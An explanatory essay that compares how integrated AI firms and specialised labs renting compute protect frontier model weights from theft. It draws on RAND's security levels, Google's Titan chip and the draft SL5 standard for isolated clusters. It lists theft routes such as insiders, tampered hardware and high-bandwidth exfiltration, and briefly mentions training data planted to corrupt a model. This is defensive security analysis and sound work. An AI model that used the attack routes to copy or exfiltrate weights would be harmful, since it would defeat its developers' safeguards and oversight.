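# Does owning the full stack make frontier AI model weights safer from theft?

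## Model weights, who might steal them, and what owning the full stack means

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists of billions or trillions of weights and a much shorter program that multiplies and adds them to turn an input into an output. Developers train the model by running vast amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the weights slightly at each step to improve the output. The result is a set of very large files, and anyone who copies them and has enough suitable hardware can run the model.

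The companies that build the strongest models, known as frontier models, mostly keep these files secret, but they store them in very different places. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, under its own cloud software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gets its computing mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), an account of the company's stock-market prospectus. All three suppliers also compete with Anthropic.

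In the AI industry, the "full stack" means everything needed to build and serve AI: chips, data centres, cloud software, models, and the products and devices that use them. An integrated firm owns most or all of these layers and develops frontier models itself. A specialised lab develops models but rents most of its computing from a compute provider, which owns and runs the machines. The two arrangements expose the weights to different people and different mistakes, and it is not obvious which is safer.

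### What a thief gets

Frontier model weights are worth stealing because training a model is very expensive and running it costs very little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of processing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model at less than half a cent. Both models date from 2023, and developers have spent far more since. A rival who wants to reproduce the weights honestly needs the data, computing and know-how, while a thief needs only hardware to run the copy and the model's architecture (how the numbers fit together), which the thief might be able to work out from the files.

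The copy also comes without most of its safeguards. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can filter requests, log what users do, close accounts, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. All of that stays behind on the developer's servers. The training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests does travel with the weights, because it is part of them, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further and wear the refusals away. Nor can the developer call a copy back. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose, as Meta has with many of its Llama models. RAND leaves such models out of its analysis, since there is no longer any point in guarding a particular copy.)

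The size of model weights makes them easier to protect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and frontier models reach terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte or recite it over the phone, and moving that much data out of a building unnoticed is hard.

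How hard it is to move stolen weights out of a facility depends on the connection. A terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a modest speed for a data centre. The weights' size therefore protects them only if the connection is slow or someone is monitoring it. The obvious remedy is an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a facility, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about it. Some thought it an extremely useful tool that need not hamper legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive to that work.

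Unlike model weights, ideas take up little space. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that the techniques that make one model better than another may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and that one glance at a screen can give them away. These techniques are found in documents, chat messages, experiments and the heads of engineers who change jobs. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but it cannot do that with what its staff know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues separately list 44 lines of attack for ideas, and find that keeping ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and remote work.

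A rival can also imitate a model without accessing its weight files. In distillation, the rival trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. RAND counts this among its lines of attack on weights, but owning the machines makes little difference because the rival collects the answers through the ordinary customer interface.

### Who might try, and how RAND measures the defence

IAPS names China and Russia as the states most likely to target AI data centres. Criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees also have motives, and a defence that stops one type of attacker may do nothing against another. The field now distinguishes these attackers using a scale from RAND's 2024 study. Some AI developers have since used the scale to state their security targets, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a detailed data-centre standard, is named after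 its top level.

RAND interviewed about thirty experts, including government security officials, information-security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and searched the literature for attacks that had worked in practice. It identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Many are routine concerns for any security team, such as outdated software or an employee tricked into giving away a password. Others involve the equipment or the building, such as a component tampered with before delivery, a visitor who plugs in a device (RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer), electromagnetic signals that leak from hardware or, in the extreme case, an armed break-in. Another category covers bribing or blackmailing people, or planting them in jobs. RAND reports that attackers have already used the great majority of the 38.

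The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the skill, money and infrastructure behind an operation. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector would be for each class against an average technology company with ordinary protection. They judged eight of the vectors to be probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore overlook them.

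Each of the five security levels answers to one class of attacker:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack everything on the internet at random.
- SL2 should stop most professional hackers who act opportunistically and put moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
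- SL5 should stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart the class of attacker assigned to its level, whereas for SL5 that claim need only be plausible.

SL3 is the first level to include insiders, people whose jobs give them access to systems that hold or process the weights. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest remaining risks to a company that has reached only SL2. Its description of SL3 gives company employees as the example. People disagree about whether a compute provider's staff also count as insiders, and much of the argument about ownership depends on the answer.

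RAND also describes a benchmark for each level, listing the measures that would probably be the minimum. Each list includes the measures from the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. By SL4, defenders can't rely on software alone at critical points and have to build the protection into hardware. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

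The upper half of this scale rests more on judgement than on data. RAND's experts agreed closely about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed about what states can do, partly because most state operations never become public. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

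RAND's benchmarks do not settle who should own the machines. At the bottom of the scale, RAND advises companies to rely on modern cloud providers and existing security products, because products built in-house are more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than to fix them. At SL5, it restricts hardware and software to what a company develops itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. A company can meet that condition by owning a layer or by using a sufficiently trustworthy supplier.

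### The layers, and where the weights are

The bottom layer of the stack consists of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's equivalents are its tensor processing units (TPUs). A chip needs the weights in its memory in usable form while it computes with them, so disk encryption doesn't protect them then. The data centre around the chips includes power, cooling, cables and doors, as well as technicians who can physically touch the machines. Cloud software runs on top of this. It assigns jobs to machines, controls who can log in, and often manages the keys that unlock the files. Its administrators may have wider access than anyone who works on the building. The next layer is the model, with the developer's own code around it. Products and devices at the top send requests down and get answers back, normally without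 access to the weights.

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of accelerators and change constantly. The system periodically saves a complete copy, called a checkpoint, so that a breakdown does not waste weeks of work. Late checkpoints are nearly as valuable as the finished model, and a long training run leaves many of them.

Weight files can stay encrypted in storage, where their security then depends on who controls the keys. RAND's SL2 benchmark already calls for keeping weights off laptops and storing every key in a dedicated management system. But researchers keep working with a model after it is finished, for instance by training it further for a special purpose, and each project may need access to the weights or another copy of them.

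Serving, when the model answers customers, is the hardest stage to protect. The developer sends copies of the weights to many machines, often at several sites, and those machines must accept requests from the internet all day. At SL5, RAND would keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except in production use, where it says more research is needed. The developer may also let another organisation hold a full copy and run the model on its own premises.

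Phones and laptops are too small to run a frontier model, so they matter chiefly as a route into the developer's network. RAND describes the theft from LastPass, a password manager company, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

Several companies may therefore help protect one set of files. According to IAPS, the most urgent gaps in data-centre security include weaknesses that several vendors and providers share responsibility for.

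### Who owns what

As of late 2026, seven companies that develop large AI models hold the layers roughly as follows.

| Company | Chips | Data centres | Cloud software | Models | Products and devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs TPUs; also buys Nvidia GPUs | Owns and leases | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, Pixel phones |
| Microsoft | Designs Maia chips; also buys Nvidia GPUs | Owns and leases | Azure | Own MAI models; also offers other labs' models | Windows, Office, Copilot |
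| Amazon | Designs Trainium and Inferentia; also buys Nvidia GPUs | Owns and leases | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Own Nova models; also offers other labs' models | Online shop, Alexa, Echo speakers |
| Meta | Designs MTIA chips; also buys Nvidia GPUs | Owns and leases | In-house, mainly for its own services | Llama and later models | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, smart glasses |
| SpaceX with xAI | Buys Nvidia GPUs | Runs its own; rents capacity to Anthropic | In-house | Grok | X, Starlink |
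| OpenAI | First own chip announced in June 2026; otherwise uses suppliers' chips | Leases | Mostly rents | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex |
| Anthropic | Uses four suppliers' chips; own design team forming | Rents from cloud companies; leases dedicated sites | Mostly rents; own software spreads work across clouds | Claude | Claude apps, Claude Code |

Google comes closest to owning the full stack, but it does not make its own chips. It designs TPUs with partners such as Broadcom, an American chip company, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. No company in the table owns a factory that could produce its leading accelerators. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, runs its own data centres but fills them with Nvidia hardware. It also rents capacity to Anthropic, under an agreement that the market-research firm IDC (2026) describes as a single large block of power,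 buildings, networking, operations and GPUs. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX come to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini.

The specialised labs are meanwhile moving down the stack. In June 2026 OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip for running finished models that it developed with Broadcom, and described its business as a "full-stack platform". However, OpenAI will install the chips with data-centre partners, and it is also leasing the 10-gigawatt campus described in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic confirmed in August that it was hiring its own chip designers, according to *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude* (The Standard). *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) adds that Samsung will reportedly manufacture the chips.

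Anthropic's accounts suggest that a specialised lab is still far from owning its machines. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to prospectus figures reported by the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might gain insight into its business. That is a worry about competition, and the passage Forlini quotes does not extend it to theft.

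Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's programme of dedicated sites and leased chips. Calling the sites Anthropic's own data centres would be an overstatement, because partners find the land and power and manage the buildings. Anthropic named Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. At the sites that Anthropic announced with the asset manager Macquarie (2026), Macquarie-managed funds and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, will own the platform, and Anthropic will be the main tenant.

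One company may therefore own the building, another may own the chips, a third may run the site, and the lab may or may not hold the encryption keys. For the security of the weights, ownership matters less than who can log in to the machines, open the racks and release the keys. An investment fund that never sends anyone near a server has much less access to the machines than a cloud company whose administrators run the software underneath the model. Anthropic uses four makes of chip (Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD), so any hardware protection for Claude has to work on each kind that holds its weights.

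Some people who think about weight security conclude that full ownership allows the strongest protection, because a single company can design every layer around the weights and keep outsiders away from all of them. A lab that rents its machines has to trust staff it did not hire and equipment it cannot fully inspect.

Others consider integrated firms harder to defend because they have more employees, products, devices and cloud customers, and therefore more points where an attacker could try to get in (a larger "attack surface").

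The remaining view is that technical barriers can substitute for ownership. Its proponents mainly hope to use confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. This would let a lab keep its weights secret from the company whose machines it rents.

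## The case that owning everything allows the strongest protection

The argument for full ownership starts from the fact that accelerators can compute only with decrypted weights, so every data centre that trains or serves a model holds them unencrypted somewhere. A developer that employs the people who run and repair those machines can choose them and set their rules, while a developer that uses a supplier has to rely on a contract.

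The argument also depends on lead times. Stopping the most capable states takes shielded buildings, chips with particular circuits, and staff who have been through long vetting, and these need decisions years before the model worth stealing exists. A company that owns its chips, buildings and cloud can make these decisions itself, while a renter has to persuade a chip maker, a landlord and a site operator, all of whom have other customers. On this view, only an owner is free to do everything SL5 requires, even if no owner has done it yet.

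This claim is about what is possible, so careless integrated firms don't refute it. It is false if a company that rents its infrastructure can arrange the same protection, or if part of that protection is beyond any single company, however much it owns.

### What a person beside the machine can do

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues treats a chip's compute cores as a likely target for physical attack because sensitive data "must exist unencrypted during computation". Confidential computing reduces the exposed area but doesn't eliminate it. The AI security company Irregular explains that a model inside the protected area still runs on unencrypted weights.

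Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in September 2024, describes how a rogue technician might attack the company's servers. The technician could steal a drive, or freeze a memory module and remove it to read elsewhere. A device plugged into an expansion slot might copy data from a running server, and a debugging tool attached to the circuit board might give access to whatever the processor is handling. A tap on a network cable would pick up any unencrypted traffic. Google cannot keep everyone away from the machines, because people have to install and repair them.

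The technicians and contractors in that account are Google's own, so ownership does not remove insider threats, but it lets the company design its machines to guard against them. Google makes its own server boards and leaves off the connectors that an attacker would use. It never keeps a disk's key permanently on the machine that holds the disk, so a stolen drive contains only scrambled data. Where Google uses another maker's server design, as in its X4 cloud machines, it passes the management traffic through its own processor to avoid relying on that maker's login system. A lab that rents servers can ask for features like these, but it cannot redesign the boards itself.

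### How a hardware root of trust works

Once the weights are encrypted, their safety depends on protecting the key. Before a server receives the key, the key's owner needs to know that nobody has replaced the server's start-up software with a version that copies whatever it decrypts. The software cannot reliably check itself, because whoever altered it could have altered the check too. A hardware root of trust instead starts the check from a separate component with its own built-in secret key.

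Google's version is Titan, a small chip that the company first designed in 2014 and fits to servers, network equipment and other data-centre devices. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* and a companion document on start-up checks by Google Cloud describe the sequence:

1. In the factory, the chip generates a random secret and burns it permanently into its own circuits. The equipment that programs the chip never receives the secret. It collects only a matching public key, which goes into a Google database so that Google can later recognise the chip as genuine.
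2. When the server powers on, Titan holds the main processor in reset. Titan tests its own memory, then uses code that nobody can rewrite to check the signature on its own firmware (the low-level software that starts a piece of hardware).
3. Titan checks the signature on the main processor's firmware and lets the processor start only after that check succeeds.
4. Each layer of software takes a digital fingerprint of the next one before handing over to it.
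5. Titan unlocks the server's credential only if the fingerprints match the versions that Google has approved for that machine. The credential identifies the server to the rest of the fleet, and a server without it gets no work.
6. The service that holds the keys to stored data can make the machine's identity and firmware a condition of releasing them.

Google Cloud describes the final step for its storage services. If the same condition were applied to a model, any server that failed the earlier checks would be unable to read the encrypted weight file.

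The scheme also helps Google recover from its own mistakes. If researchers find a hole in the operating system, Google issues new credentials that work only with the repaired version and revokes the old ones, so unrepaired machines drop out of the fleet. Titan protects its own firmware similarly, giving each version only the keys for that version and earlier ones, so an old, faulty version cannot open a credential that Google has tied to a newer version.

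All this establishes which software a server started with, but it does not show that the software is free of security flaws, and it won't stop an employee who logs in with valid permission. A separate security chip is also physically vulnerable, because someone with access to the board could insert a device between the chip and the processor and try to capture the unlocked credential. Google addresses this by moving the root of trust inside the processor's package, using a design called Caliptra, and distrusting every cable and circuit board outside it.

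Google's Titan chip is good evidence for the ownership argument, up to a point. Google controls the chip's design, the board it sits on, the service that issues credentials and the system that rolls out updates, so it can change them together. According to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2018* (2018), a live blog of a Google talk on Titan, the company wanted its own chip partly because that allowed a better audit. But Google does not own the whole chain. The chips receive their identities in a room at an outside contractor's plant, so Google fills the room with cameras, automates the process and keeps people out while it runs. Google has also shared much of the know-how through OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source root-of-trust projects it contributes to, so other companies can build on the same ideas without owning a cloud.

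A renter has a harder time getting a say over which software counts as approved. On Google's servers, Google sets that policy through its credential system. When Gemini runs there, Google also owns the weights and bears the loss if the policy is wrong. When a customer's model runs there, Google sets the policy for the layers underneath, but the customer bears much of the loss. The customer can ask for attestation, which is signed evidence of what the hardware is running, but this gives it less control than setting the policy would.

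### What Google has published about its AI chips

Titan guards the start-up of a server. Weights in use sit mostly in the memory of the accelerators, about which Google has published less.

Thiergart and colleagues list what an accelerator would need at SL5. It should have its own root of trust and be able to attest to its state. It should control access to its own memory, so that the host (the ordinary computer that feeds it work) cannot read the weights even if an attacker controls the host. The links between accelerators should carry only encrypted data, and tamper protection should cover the places where data is unencrypted. The accelerator should also run only programs that the developer has authorised.

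The published features of Google's chips cover some of this. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), a presentation on Google's seventh-generation TPU, lists an integrated root of trust, secure start-up, controls on testing and debugging, and support for two industry standards that help a host identify and check an attached device. It describes confidential computing as a key requirement for Google's internal users as well as its cloud customers. The slides do not mention tamper protection for the compute cores or encryption of the links between chips, over which up to 9,216 chips share memory. Google Cloud's account of its servers adds only that some of its machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms", without naming the chips. Google may well have added protections it has not published, but outsiders cannot assume that it has.

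In November 2025 Google described a "hardened TPU platform" for Private AI Compute, its service for processing personal data in the cloud. Google called the platform's protection "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, the protected area that confidential computing relies on). The platform begins with the sixth-generation TPU. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, included the platform in a 100-person-day review of the service. However, the service is meant to keep users' data from everyone else, including Google, rather than to protect Google's weights from a spy agency, although some of the same hardware would serve both purposes.

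The next step is Google's TPU 8tx chip, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists as "coming soon". Google describes it as optimised for secure and confidential inference (running a finished model) and good for small-scale training, so it is evidently not meant for large training runs.

Owning the data centre does little to close these gaps if the chips come from someone else. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's processor, and that makers of commercial chips leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. xAI owns its buildings but fills them with Nvidia hardware, so it faces the same limits as a company that rents. Only a company that designs its own accelerators can add the missing circuits itself, and even Google shares the work with Broadcom, TSMC and now MediaTek,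 which designed the eighth-generation inference chip, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026). Sharing the work matters because, as Thiergart and colleagues warn, an attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass every other safeguard.

An attacker who controls the host might combine small, authorised operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that future chips could check the order of operations. A developer without any influence over chip design could instead bundle operations into larger programs, verify in advance that none of these programs leaks data, and run only those programs. This is more work for the developer but doesn't require the chip maker's cooperation.

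### Inside an isolated cluster

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical members include engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force plans for an attack equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. To defend against such an attack, Thiergart and colleagues propose an isolated cluster, a group of machines with no connection to outside networks.

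The cluster sits in what they call a Red Zone, built to US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. People enter one at a time through two interlocking doors, and phones and other wireless devices stay outside. The rooms block radio waves and the power supply is filtered, because a computer's emissions and its changing use of electricity can reveal what it is processing. The racks that hold the most sensitive models have a further layer of shielding, rated to cut signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Cables carrying traffic from those racks out of the zone run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even if the traffic is encrypted. Areas with no network path to anything in the Red Zone, even those in the same building, are called Black Zones.

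Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and there must always be two of them. Everyone else, including visiting repair technicians, needs a continuous escort. Staff in every tier fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The top two tiers also face interviews, and the company rescreens the highest tier every 13 months. Staff in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts, those in the fourth and fifth must also give notice of travel, and those in the fifth must also accept restrictions on later jobs. Two people, including at least one from the top tier, must approve any operation on the weights.

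Inside the Red Zone, the most sensitive models are kept in smaller "Weight Enclaves". Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody may write code interactively. Researchers, and the AI models that increasingly do research for them, run experiments in the wider isolated network outside the enclaves. A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to make copying the weights impractical even if every other defence fails.

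Each enclave must stay within one facility and cannot connect to other enclaves over a network, so anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. A developer that trains one model across several sites might find this unworkable, and Thiergart and colleagues list it as one of their main open questions. Incoming data also has to wait in a separate staging area while the company screens it for hidden attacks, such as examples planted to corrupt a model in training. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no screening method is yet good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

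An isolated cluster of this kind has no public-facing systems, so it can't run a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues say its main use would be in an AI lab that is close to automating its own research, where the model is valuable inside the company. The case for ownership therefore applies to models that a firm keeps for internal use. Once Google puts a model into Search, these defences no longer apply to it.

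Here too, controlling who enters a building matters more than owning it. A tenant that occupied a whole site could, if the lease allowed it, escort the landlord's technicians like any other visitors. That tenant would be closer to the standard than an owner that let its own repair crews come and go unescorted.

### Decisions that cannot wait

The task force wants the leading labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. These aims fit together because the first version of the standard (0.1, March 2026) concentrates on the slow work of construction, hardware and building a vetted workforce. A lab would get these ready early, work more or less normally, and impose the harsher restrictions only when a model warranted them. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, estimates on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*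 that the switch would take three to six months. It also says that, on the current course, labs will probably automate their research before they reach SL5.

The deadline for adding security features is especially firm for chips, because designers must include them before "tapeout", when the finished design goes to the factory. Buyers therefore have to state their needs while the chip is still being planned, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that influence over chip makers' plans "cannot be gained retroactively". For buildings, IAPS similarly finds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset than to add later, which is sometimes impossible.

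Waiting for someone else's agreement is a disadvantage under these conditions, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) suggests that renters would have a lot to negotiate. The think tank compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training and found that none had been written for that purpose. A renter therefore cannot rely on an existing certificate in its lease to cover checkpoints or the links between accelerators. The analysis covers only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant, because adding other ownership models and uses makes the problem "fractal". NIST, the US standards agency, has not filled this gap in standards so far. Its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, offers only basic recommendations.

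The foundation also notes that few companies make specialised AI hardware, which weakens every buyer's bargaining position. That hurts an integrated firm that buys Nvidia chips as well as a lab that rents them.

However, much of the SL5 standard covers how labs should deal with other companies. Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to put the required chip features into purchase contracts, to test sample chips before accepting a delivery, and to make suppliers pass the same duties on to their subcontractors. They would place outside developers in the same five vetting tiers as employees. They thank Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and the security chief of Fluidstack, Anthropic's data-centre partner, among others. This doesn't mean those people endorse the document, but specialised labs and their suppliers evidently think it worth their time.

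Some of the standard's controls work against doing everything in-house. Where an encrypted link joins two facilities, the standard calls for two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that one company's mistake does not expose the traffic. It also favours a diverse supply base, since a firm that made every component itself would risk repeating the same error in all of them. But where the risk from suppliers is unacceptable, it calls for companies to develop critical components themselves or have them custom-built. SL5 seems to need a mixture of in-house and outside components that doesn't match how any company is organised.

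Inspection is a problem for owners. The draft would let a company's own security chief, or a site manager, certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such self-certification is meaningful compared with government accreditation. A lab that rents has an independent reason to check its landlord's work, while an owner would have to set up an independent check deliberately.

Owning its buildings doesn't give a company the state's powers either. Private firms can't investigate a job applicant the way an intelligence agency can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will require labs, cloud companies and government to work together. An owner also still needs its researchers to accept its security measures. Thiergart said that strict compartments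 of information would reduce productivity too much, and that getting top engineers to move to the desert to work beside the machines would be extremely hard.

### RAND's inference data centre, and whether a renter could order one

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) uses "vertically integrated" in its subtitle to describe an engineering method, in which one design effort carries a single system from the initial concept down to the circuits. In business, the term means that one company owns successive stages of production, so the subtitle is not an endorsement of firms like Google. A company can own every stage and still assemble its data centres from general-purpose parts that different departments designed for different reasons.

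RAND describes a purpose-built SL5 site that runs trained models but does not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. One-way links alone are not enough, because requests must go in and answers must come out, so RAND adds protocols for exchanges between the parts. It also calls for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design does what its specification requires. The design keeps features to a minimum, which helps keep the amount to verify manageable. According to RAND, the proposed sites could use proven technology and go ahead today. It recommends that interested parties start on detailed designs and prototypes.

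In their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, RAND's Steve Comer and the consultant William Young explain how they arrived at a design of this sort. They started with the losses the site must prevent and only later considered particular attacks. Then they listed every step involved in running the site and cut as many as they could. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tightly restricted deliveries and very few people on site. It also tolerates delays and works intermittently.

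RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its model every few weeks and answers millions of people at once could not run its main business from such a site, whether or not it owned the site.

The same limits make the site easier for a renter to commission. In a training cluster, researchers change the code all the time, so whoever controls the infrastructure has to keep making security decisions. At a site with fixed software and hardly any staff, a lab could settle most of those decisions before opening. It could agree them in one contract, watch the construction, inspect the finished site and then deliver the model. The lab would need a builder willing to work to its specification and an operator willing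 to give up routine access, but it would not need to buy a cloud company.

A renter would still depend on others for the accelerators. RAND's claim that proven technology is sufficient suggests that nobody needs to invent a new accelerator first. But a renter who buys off-the-shelf chips cannot inspect their circuits, and the concept-to-circuit method is weakest for such chips. A Google project would have an advantage here, though only for the parts that Google designs itself.

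In June 2026 Google Cloud (2026) announced that it and Apple, with Intel and Nvidia taking part, had built a platform on Google's cloud that meets the security and transparency goals of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system for handling iPhone users' AI requests. Apple designs its own chips and devices, but it chose to extend its protections onto a competitor's machines. Apple's system is about the privacy of users' data, and few customers have Apple's bargaining power. Even so, the example shows that a provider will rebuild part of its service around a customer's security rules if the customer is important enough. Anthropic is also an important customer. Its expanded deal with Google will supply 3.5 gigawatts of computing in 2027, according to The Next Web.

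The owner might be a government rather than a company. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes small government pilot sites for inference, followed by full-scale SL5 facilities that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these facilities and run them jointly with industry, much as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. AI labs, chip makers and cloud companies would all contribute. Like the RAND study, Nevo expects SL5 to need government help, and says that no existing site can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. If that is right, no company that owns its full stack has yet used that control to reach SL5.

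### Who can afford it

Another argument for ownership is economic. Much of the cost of security is fixed. For example, designing a security chip costs about the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million. If the design cost $100 million (an invented figure), a company with two million servers would pay $50 for each, while one with 50,000 servers would pay $2,000. According to Google Cloud, variants of Titan also go into Pixel phones and the security keys that Google sells to the public, which spreads the cost further. The cost of the software that detects outdated firmware and withdraws credentials is likewise spread across the whole fleet.

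But this is an argument for large fleets, and the owner of a large fleet can rent it out. Google's customers also use servers with Titan chips, and their fees help pay for the design. A specialised lab that uses a big cloud therefore gets much of the same benefit as the cloud's owner. A lab that moves into dedicated sites with smaller operators looks worse off, because those operators have fewer machines over which to spread the design cost, unless they buy components that someone else has already designed.

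Shared fleets also have security problems of their own, because their owners build them for many kinds of work. Google Cloud describes its infrastructure as "designed to be multi-tenant from the start", meaning that many customers share it, and it counts those customers among the threats to its servers. One customer might try to pick up traces of another's data from shared hardware, or rent a whole machine and plant something that affects the next user. Google has defences against both, and they must work while the fleet keeps serving everyone. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". Their alternative was to remove functions, which a cloud company cannot do to a fleet that its customers rely on.

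Scale lowers the cost of only some security measures. A security chip, a key management system or a method of verifying software can protect every machine a company owns at little extra cost. A shielded building with its own vetted staff and isolated network protects only what is inside it, and a company that opens a second site has to pay for most of it again. These site-specific measures separate SL5 from ordinary good practice. A rich integrated firm could pay for them, but so could a well-funded lab or a government.

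A company that can afford strong security may not pay for it. Nevo argues that AI companies underinvest in security because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily falls behind rivals that do not. Owning the full stack changes neither incentive, so a company that could build an isolated cluster without anyone's permission may still choose not to.

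## The case that integrated firms are harder to defend

The argument is that an integrated firm is harder to defend because it has to protect every layer it owns, and its size gives attackers more targets. Google, for example, trains Gemini and then runs it in Search, in its office software, on phones and in a cloud that other companies rent. All of this takes machines, software and people, and an attacker who wants the weights can start with whichever is weakest.

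If attackers have a 1% chance each year of seriously compromising any given team in a company (an invented figure), and the outcomes for different teams are independent, their chance of compromising at least one of *n* teams in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten teams and 63% for a hundred.

But a compromised team matters only if the attacker can get from it to the weights. If one intrusion in twenty reaches them, the yearly risk of theft across the hundred teams falls to about 5%, half that of a ten-team company where every intrusion leads to the weights. A big company can therefore be safer than a small one if its internal barriers hold. The case against integrated firms is that these barriers are constantly under pressure, because products require copies of the weights in more places and shared systems can give an intruder a route to them.

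### Google's staff, products and regions

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 194,668 employees at the end of March 2026 (Alphabet, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each have far fewer. Alphabet's figure includes salespeople, lawyers and the staff of its other ventures, most of whom don't work on models. It is therefore a better guide to how many work accounts an attacker could try to hijack than to how many people can read the weights.

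Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that all seven Google products with more than two billion monthly users already used Gemini models. The Gemini app had reached a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In Search, people now move between AI Overviews (generated summaries above the results) and AI Mode (a chat-style search), which Pichai described in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) as one seamless experience.

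Google's business with outside customers is growing even faster. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% year on year in the second quarter of 2026 and 103% in the third, to $30.71 billion. Xinhua attributed the increase to business demand for AI infrastructure and services. Many of these customers run their own code on Google's machines, which ordinary Search users cannot do.

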